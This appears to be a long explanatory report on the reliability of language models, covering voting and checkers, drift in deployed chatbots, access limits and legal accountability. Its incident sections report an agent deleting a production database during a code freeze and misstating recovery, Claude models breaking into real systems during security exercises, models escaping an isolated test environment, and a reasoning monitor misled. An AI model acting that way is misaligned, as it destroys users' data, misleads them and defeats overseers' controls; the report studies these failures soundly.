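The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each move fits in a short request that leaves out the rest of the history, and a program can count votes by matching identical answers. The model's errors were also close to random. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong both times.

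A few steps in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Voting would have failed on a step where the model gave a particular wrong move more often than the right one. If it gave the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%, the vote would pick the right move only 23% of the time, and that one step would probably ruin the whole solution.

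*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, also attributes MAKER's success to combining very small steps with a cross-check on each. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle exactly, so their result serves as a demonstration of the method. The method would be difficult to apply to contract summaries, because two good summaries rarely match word for word, and a model that misunderstands a clause may leave the termination fee out of every summary being voted on.

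### When the vote itself fails

The program that counts the votes can also go wrong. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a study of a system that reads official web pages about chemicals and lists each substance's hazard codes. Three models read the same page, and the system kept every code that at least two of them reported. The researchers ran the system ten times on each of nine substances and counted a run as a failure unless the whole list was correct.

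| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote of all three | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote did much better than the two weaker models but no better than the best one. It failed only once, when a server error prevented Gemini from answering. The other two models then had to agree on every code, and one of them left a code out.

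If the vote count fails with probability v, and the models outvote the right answer with probability m, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v) × m. Adding models can reduce m but not v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if the count failed 5% of the time, the low end of the system's estimated failure rate would be 8.3%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

The estimates also depend on the operational profile, the mix of inputs in real use. The researchers assumed that 80% of substances would have several hazard codes and 20% only one. Allowing the 20% to vary from 5% to 35% widened their predicted range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The study also used only nine hand-picked substances, and ten runs on one substance are far from ten independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance only once, they could no longer tell whether the vote or the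 best model was more reliable.

### A strict checker

A checker tests each answer against the requirements of the task, so it can catch a mistake that every model makes. It also lets people use a model that usually fails, since they can run it many times and keep an answer that passes.

The checker has to be very strict, however. Suppose it accepts every valid proof but also 1% of the invalid ones. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are valid, it would accept those 100 and 99 invalid ones, so almost half of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

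Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

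Claude might well write a different proof on another run, or fail to find one, but this doesn't affect the proof that Lean has already checked. Mathematicians can rely on that proof without knowing Claude's success rate, but they need to trust the checker and make sure that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of some other statement. Checking the statement still requires human judgement, but it is far shorter than the proof.

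The same work also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. In 1976 Gary Miller described a version of the primality test that makes no random choices, but its correctness depended on this hypothesis, which was then unproved. The proof establishes that Miller's version is always right. For a number of about 300 digits, though, it has to try bases up to roughly a million, while 20 random bases bring the chance of error below one in a trillion. The random test is likely to remain more practical.

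Automatic checking works only where people can define "correct" precisely enough for a program to test it. The rules of a proof are that precise. Ordinary software is harder to check, because it may pass all its tests and still fail on an input nobody tried, or follow its specification exactly when the customer wanted something else.

### Checking how an agent works

Software can watch for known mistakes in how an agent works, even when nobody can fully check the result beforehand. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested "runtime policies", rules that apply when an agent reaches a situation that led to failures in the past. The software then either gives the agent a short instruction or blocks its next command. In one case, an agent started a server, confirmed that it worked and ended its session, which shut the server down. Following the policy, the software instructed the agent to restart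 the server in a way that would keep it running, then test it again.

Agarwal and Jain ran agents twice on each of 87 command-line tasks. With the policies, the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved both times (its pass^2) rose from 64.4% to 73.6%. The share it solved at least once rose only from 86.2% to 87.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from tasks the model could already solve some of the time. The total cost rose by 47.7%, largely because Sol's policies intervened on 81 of the 87 tasks.

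They also tested whether the content of the instructions mattered or whether any interruption would do. On 14 tasks, with two attempts each, a cheaper model called GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded as follows:

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No policy | 11 |
| Relevant instruction or block | 17 |
| General review message at the same moments | 10 |
| Instruction to verify the result | 11 |
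| Instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 |

General advice to check the work made almost no difference. The specific policies did better than the general advice, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The policies also couldn't make up for missing ability. On one task, they got the agent to compare its program's output with the original, but both attempts still failed.

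Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software behind these policies, so they have a financial interest in the result. They also wrote the policies after studying failures on the same set of tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

### Which tasks have a checker

Many tasks have a checker for only part of what people want:

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't settle |
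|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Splitting a number into two factors | Whether their product is the original number | Nothing further |
| Computer program | Results on chosen tests | Behaviour on other inputs, unless someone proves it |
| Booking change | Dates, prices and the airline's rules | Whether the customer wanted that flight |
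| Investment advice | Whether the percentages add up to 100 | Whether the advice suits the client |
| Contract summary | Whether each quotation appears in the contract | Whether the summary omits something important |

People can sometimes redesign a task so that a program can check more of it. For example, a company could require every contract summary to include a line for the termination fee, with the clause quoted word for word. An ordinary program could then reject any summary that lacked the line or misquoted the contract. But if the model wrote "none", someone would still have to read the contract to confirm it.

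## Observations of deployed systems over time

Laboratory researchers try to keep the model and its settings the same between tests, but the makers of publicly used products can change them on any day, often without telling anyone. People learn about these products mostly from questioning them repeatedly, companies' own accounts of faults, and incidents in which something went badly wrong.

### Asking the same questions every day

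Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff hand-graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They graded the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, balance on civic questions, and consistency. Full Fact defined consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone words the question differently.

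The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. They were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations.

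Consistency can cause errors when a chatbot keeps giving the same answer after the facts change. A hammer doesn't have this problem, because its performance doesn't depend on current information. Suppose the government raises a weekly allowance from £40 to £45 on a Sunday night. A chatbot that answers "£40" every day is right until then and wrong from Monday, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

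An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday doesn't prove that the product changed. Suppose a chatbot has a fixed 80% chance of answering a certain question correctly. The chance that it is wrong one day and right the next is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Ten weeks contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so an observer who asks daily should expect about 11 such apparent corrections even if the model never changes.

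One question a day is enough to reveal a change that lasts for weeks, such as a fall from 80% correct in the first five weeks to 40% in the last five. To detect an overnight change, an observer would have to ask many questions a day. If a chatbot is right half the time, the probability of ten wrong answers on Sunday followed by ten right ones on Monday is about one in a million.

In an earlier five-month trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots that it asked about false claims. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, and in one case a new error replaced the old one. The charity's own articles may explain some of the corrections, because chatbots that search the web can find published fact checks. The 39 errors don't give an error rate for ordinary use, since most people's questions are not about false claims. The testers also couldn't tell which model version an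 app's users were getting.

A product can change while someone is studying it. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study of how AI products answer American voters' questions. During the study, around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. Answers from before and after that date were so different that averaging them would not have described either version.

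### Lists that never repeat

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend headphones will accept many different answers. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a market research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks AI products' answers, wanted to know whether such recommendations are stable enough to measure. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* notes that both work in marketing and neither is a data scientist.

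Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a test in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times in late 2025. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google had less than a one in 100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of giving it in the same order. Claude repeated lists only slightly more often.

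The brands on the lists varied much less. Communicate Online reports that the three most frequently mentioned brands appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose ten brands appear in answers independently of one another, three with a 70% chance each and seven with a 30% chance each. Two answers will both include or both omit any given brand 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They will match on all ten only 0.58¹⁰ of the time, or about once in 230 comparisons. The lists therefore almost never repeat, even though each brand's chance of appearing stays the same.

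A shopper who asks once learns little about what the product usually recommends, but someone who asks 100 times can estimate it fairly well. If the volunteers divided their runs evenly, each prompt went to each product about 82 times. With that many runs, the estimate for a brand that appears in 68% of answers would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

The study can't show how much of the variation came from the models' random draws. The companies may have changed their products during the two months of testing, and the volunteers may have had different account settings and locations. In metrology terms, the study measured something closer to reproducibility than repeatability. It also doesn't show whether the recommendations were good, since a chatbot might mention a brand often only because people write about it often. The finding that a brand's frequency can be measured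 is commercially useful to a company that sells such measurements, though the researchers' warning about rankings is unfavorable to some tracking products.

### A new model under the old name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give, while the older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but most of the programs would have failed in software that ran them automatically.

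Developers can now avoid many such surprises by choosing a fixed version, as OpenAI advises for products. People who use a chatbot through its website or app generally get whichever version the company is running. A fixed version lasts only until the provider retires it. A law firm that has checked 300 contract summaries without finding a failure must then repeat those checks on the replacement. A firm with its own copy of an open-weight model can run it for as long as it likes.

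### Three faults in six weeks

Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how faults in the company's servers and software lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Anthropic's first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
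| A wrong setting on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
| An error in a compiler | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of consideration | August 25–26 | September 4 |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

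Some users were affected more than the average suggests. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If the 0.8% had all come from such users, one user in 125 would have received only affected answers, while the other 124 would have noticed no problem. This is why Anthropic found users' reports confusing and contradictory.

The compiler error was harder to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and could come and go depending on what the chip had calculated just before or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the error until engineers removed it, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

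Anthropic's regular tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says its tests were too noisy. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.24 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts the score by almost one point. To detect the fall with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 125,000 questions before the change and another 125,000 after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 4.8 points, which is much easier to detect, but only if the test requests pass through the same servers as the public's.

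In a public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes of the faults in its models' output, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Privacy rules had limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the account is more credible because it is detailed and includes the company's own mistakes.

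A mechanic can often see that a wrench is wearing out, because its jaws become rounded and slip on the bolt. Other tools drift without visible signs. A torque wrench, which clicks when a bolt is tight enough, may click too early or too late as its spring ages, so workshops have it calibrated at set intervals. A language model's customers can run a similar check by having it summarise the same set of contracts, whose contents they know, every week. But a spring usually ages slowly and in one direction, whereas a provider can change its service for all customers overnight and reverse the change before the next check.

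### One deleted database

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst thing a system might do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out a programming agent made by Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, the agent deleted data from his production database, which holds the live records a product depends on. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data (Fortune, 2025), but he recovered it himself. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known how to recover the data.

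Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases, which programmers use for experiments, from production databases. It also improved its system for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the code. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and pointed to backups that customers can restore with one click. These measures limit the damage from a destructive command, but they do not make the agent less likely to choose one.

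One incident shows that an outcome is possible but not how common it is. Nobody has published the number of sessions in which Replit's agent left the database intact, and newspapers don't report such sessions. Even a low rate may not be reassuring when the failure is severe. If an agent deleted a database once in 10,000 sessions and a company ran 50 sessions a day, the company would lose a database about every 200 days.

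### Why access sets the limit

The worst result of rolling a twenty-sided die is the number the player least wants. The player may lose a lot of money on the roll, but the size of the bet determines how much. Similarly, an agent's output is only text until other software runs it as a command, so the worst outcome depends on which commands the software accepts and what those commands can reach.

For an agent that works on a company's customer records, the worst case might change as follows:

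| What the agent can reach | Worst direct effect on the records |
|---|---|
| A copy with invented names, and no network connection | Damage to the copy |
| The live records, read-only, with a network connection | Publication of all of them |
| The live records, with permission to change them, and hourly backups that it can't reach | Loss of up to an hour's changes, plus the time needed to restore the rest |
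| The live records and all the backups, with permission to delete both | Permanent loss of everything |

Like the cap on refunds discussed earlier, these limits apply regardless of the model's probabilities. They come from ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and test, and they still apply if the model is replaced, provided the new model can't bypass them.

### When the barrier is missing

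Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents in 2026 because nothing blocked their internet access. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside company. The models had to break into a practice target, and the instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases on July 30. The company found the fourth in August, then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious.

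Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later also blamed the models, saying they tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It noted that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had not tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

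Chance may have affected how badly the incidents ended. One research model stopped its attack after concluding that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same record, it continued the attack in most runs. The company therefore thinks the better ending may have been due to luck.

The number of incidents is a poor guide to how a model will behave if the same circumstances return. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when the company recreated the most serious case as a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Perhaps the harm was rare in the records because the circumstances were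 rare, like the handwritten leases that testers may leave out of a sample. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports limiting access, but it also shows that someone has to check that the limit works, because a written statement that there is no connection doesn't close one. People may also grant too much access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

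Unlike dice, a capable agent may also get through a barrier meant to contain it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A barrier works only as long as the agent can't defeat it, so engineers have to test it again when the agent improves.

Companies add monitoring in case a barrier fails. Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors for blocking harmful actions reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A missing permission blocks an action regardless of the model's reasoning.

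Removing permissions also makes an agent less useful. An agent that can't change bookings can't book the wrong flight, but it also can't rebook a stranded passenger. The owner can let the agent make changes that are easy to undo and require a person's approval for the rest, such as deleting records or sending money. The person then has far fewer decisions to check, but this safeguard fails if they approve every request without reading it.

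## Court cases, statutes and the question of who is accountable

Permissions and monitors sometimes fail, and anyone harmed as a result will want to know who is accountable. Both the developer and the user of a language model can say they had no way of knowing what it would write.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias turned that reply into a philosophical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that learn, such as those built on neural networks, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

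1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it or predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can do neither well enough.
3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that society would therefore face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as the claim that the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

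Language models fit the argument only partly. Their parameters usually stay fixed after release, so the models don't keep learning from each user. But no programmer wrote a rule that makes a model leave the termination fee out of a summary, and a random draw or the batch size may determine whether the fee is omitted.

### Replies to the argument

A driver who speeds past a school can't know whether a child will step into the road, but people blame the driver for hitting one because anyone could have foreseen that kind of accident. Similarly, a company that puts a chatbot on its website can't foresee a particular false sentence, but it knows that chatbots sometimes give false answers, and it can measure how often.

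The law of negligence, which deals with carelessness, often requires people to foresee only how likely a harm is and how large it would be. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a chatbot would mislead 20 customers a year about refunds, at a cost of $650 each, and a regular check costing $2,000 a year would prevent this. The expected loss is $13,000 a year, so the company should pay for the check, even though nobody can predict which 20 customers it will protect.

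Deciding how broadly to describe the harm is a legal version of the generality problem. Almost anyone could foresee that a chatbot would say something false, but fewer people would foresee that it might talk a user into selling a house. The outcome of a case may therefore depend on which description the court accepts.

Another reply is that using an unpredictable device is itself a decision. A casino chooses dice because nobody can predict them, and it can't refuse to pay a winner because it didn't foresee a double six. A shop that lets a model answer questions about refunds has also made a choice, since it could have sent customers to a fixed page instead. This reply works best against people who knew that the device's outputs varied and had an alternative. It doesn't show that the decision was bad, since the model might make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

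A third reply is that the law can impose strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof that they foresaw it or were careless. Many countries already apply this rule to manufacturers of defective products. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a year and one in 100,000 causes a loss of $500. The company can't tell which answers will cause losses, but it can expect about 100 such answers a year, with losses totaling $50,000, or half a cent per answer. It can add this to the price or buy insurance.

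The calculation works only if the company knows the rate and the harms are small and separate. A single fault that affected every customer on the same day could cost far more. Strict liability also determines who pays, but not who is to blame. Matthias's argument covered both moral responsibility and legal liability, so a compensation scheme addresses only the legal part.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. One concerns who deserves blame, and two concern who must explain what happened, either to the people affected or to the public. The last concerns whether engineers and users feel obliged to prevent harm. They argue for "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to people's reasons and that at least one person understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A company could pay every claim and still have nobody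 who meets the second condition.

### Who answers for a broken bit, a loaded die or a false statement

| What happens | Who usually has to answer | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| A drill bit snaps and injures a carpenter | The manufacturer, or the carpenter if the bit was worn or unsuitable for the material | Whether the bit was defective |
| A player loses money on a loaded die | Whoever loaded it, and perhaps the casino | Who altered the die, and whether the casino inspected it |
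| A company's chatbot gives a customer a false refund rule | The company | Whether it took reasonable care and the customer reasonably relied on the answer |
| A lawyer cites a court decision that a chatbot invented | The lawyer | Whether the lawyer checked |

The last row describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

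In the first two rows, an expert can examine the object afterwards. A broken bit may have a visible crack, and a loaded die stays loaded. A model that gave a false answer may give the right one when an investigator repeats the question, so the original answer is lost unless someone saved it.

### Three computers, three figures

A New York court observed this variation firsthand in *In re Weber* (2024). The beneficiary of a family trust argued that the trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier. The beneficiary's expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds would have earned in an investment fund and used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his calculations. Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot or say what sources it had relied on.

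The court itself asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021, and repeated the question on two more court computers. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, but the court thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

The court's experiment tested whether Copilot's three answers agreed with each other. It can't show whether any of them was close to the correct figure, which the court didn't report. The court also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable. Copilot advised consulting experts, and the court took this as a sign that Copilot's developers saw the need for human supervision, but the advice is weak evidence of how well Copilot calculates.

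Some variation between runs does not necessarily make evidence inadmissible. The court contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele, DNA software that New York's highest court had accepted in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). TrueAllele uses random sampling, so its results also differ slightly between runs. But experts in *Wakefield* had explained the mathematics at a hearing and pointed to published studies, and nobody had done anything similar for Copilot.

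The court held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI. It added that such evidence should first go through a Frye hearing, where a judge decides whether experts in the field generally accept the method. The decision comes from a trial-level court, and the judge had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early.

### Thirty definitions

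Judge Kevin Newsom encountered the same behaviour but viewed it more favourably. In *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld a longer sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, because earlier decisions counted this as having "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom agreed that those decisions bound the court, but thought they were wrong about the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" separately, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude what the two words mean together.

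When he asked Claude a second time, its answer was slightly different, which he admits "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The length, structure and examples varied, but the 30 answers shared what he calls a "common core": restraint involves bodily contact or some device or instrument, so pointing a gun at someone would not count.

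Newsom concluded that such variation is to be expected and may even be useful. Every speaker of American English, if asked what the phrase means, would also give an answer that differed in wording from the others but overlapped in substance. He recommended language models only as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools. His experiment had no effect on the defendant's sentence.

Newsom's method suited his question better than a single query would have. Even so, ten matching answers from one model show only, with 95% confidence, that it would answer differently no more than about 26% of the time. The answers are also less comparable to a survey than they appear, because all ten are drawn from the same probabilities, whereas ten people have learned the language separately. Jang and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers can be a poor match for those of real Americans,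 although their questions were not about word meanings.

The two judges' reactions are easier to reconcile given how their questions differed. An investment has one value on a given date, so at least two of Copilot's three figures were wrong, whereas a definition can be right in many different wordings.

### A refund and a false accusation

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide who pays for a chatbot's mistake, a question neither of those courts faced. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, didn't allow applications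 after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was for the extra fare and the rest for interest and fees.

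Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care and offered no evidence of having taken any. Rivers didn't ask whether anyone at the airline could have foreseen that particular answer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. The ruling is a small-claims decision, which other courts don't have to follow. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the answer, without which the case would have been much harder to prove.

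In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and didn't publish it. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings, and that Walters had suffered no damage.

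Walters also argued that it was careless to release a system that can invent accusations. The court rejected this because negligence depends on how carefully a company behaves, and the argument would have put OpenAI at fault just for operating ChatGPT. So even if deploying an unpredictable device is itself a decision, a plaintiff claiming negligence usually has to show that the decision was unreasonable.

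The two decisions are compatible. Moffatt, a customer, lost money by relying on a company's statement about its own prices, while Walters sued over a statement that its only known reader didn't believe.

### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes the law as a simple guardrail that should keep working as the technology changes.

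The law firm Baker Botts notes that the ban is narrow. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. A developer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The statute rejects Matthias's conclusion but still lets defendants use his main premise as evidence.

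### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union goes further for certain kinds of harm with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which updates a 1985 product liability law. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies first supply on or after that date. The 1985 law continues to cover earlier products.

Suppose a health app built on a language model tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and she is injured. Under the new rules, she has to show that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release.

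The European Union (2024) states in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, that if a product's design allows it to start acting in ways nobody expected, its maker should still have to answer for the resulting harm. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe either, so telling users that an app can make mistakes may not be enough.

The injured user would probably struggle to prove what was wrong with the model. Once she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The same presumption applies if the app did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity would still make the proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link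 to her injury, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant could claim against both the app's maker and the developer of a defective model inside it, which makes it harder for either to avoid the claim by pointing to the other. The maker usually can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if an update within the maker's control caused it. This could matter for services that change a model but keep its name.

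A company can still defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence. An AI developer might argue that nobody could have discovered that the system would produce the sentence about the dose. The user's lawyer would reply that the defect was a tendency to give dangerous medical advice, which tests could have revealed. Courts will have to decide whether the defect was the sentence or the tendency.

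The directive also has large gaps. It lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. A tenant who paid a termination fee that a summary had left out would have to sue under another law, such as contract or negligence. A business whose agent deleted its customer database couldn't claim under the directive either, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

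It is also unclear how courts will treat false statements. European Union law treats software as a product, but it does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as one. A wrong dose from a health app might count as either a software malfunction or bad information. A federal court in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death. It let product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas or expressions within it.

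### Duties that Europe has postponed

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets rules that companies must follow before anyone is harmed. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in certain products. A system used to write an ordinary contract summary for a law firm's client would normally fall outside this group.

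Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life, but it doesn't require identical answers. A system that screens applicants could word its reasons differently on every run and still comply, provided its error rate stayed acceptable. It could fail the accuracy requirement if it consistently repeated the same mistake.

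Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Other articles require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

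The delay also weakens the product liability rules for now. Under those rules, a court should presume a product is defective if it lacks the logging that the law requires. Where the logging requirement comes from the AI Act, that requirement does not apply until the new dates.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the time people have to sue. An injured person has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but generally no later than ten years after the product's release. A company that deletes its logs after seven months could comply with the Act's minimum and have little to disclose when someone sues.

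A new rule in the July regulation, which applies from December 2, 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For systems built for other purposes, the ban applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This wording seems to distinguish a system that makes the material whenever users try a known method from one that did so once and never again. Requiring the same image twice would make little sense, so "reproducible" must refer to the kind of output. The regulation doesn't specify how often an output must recur.

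### A proposed American rule on machine evidence

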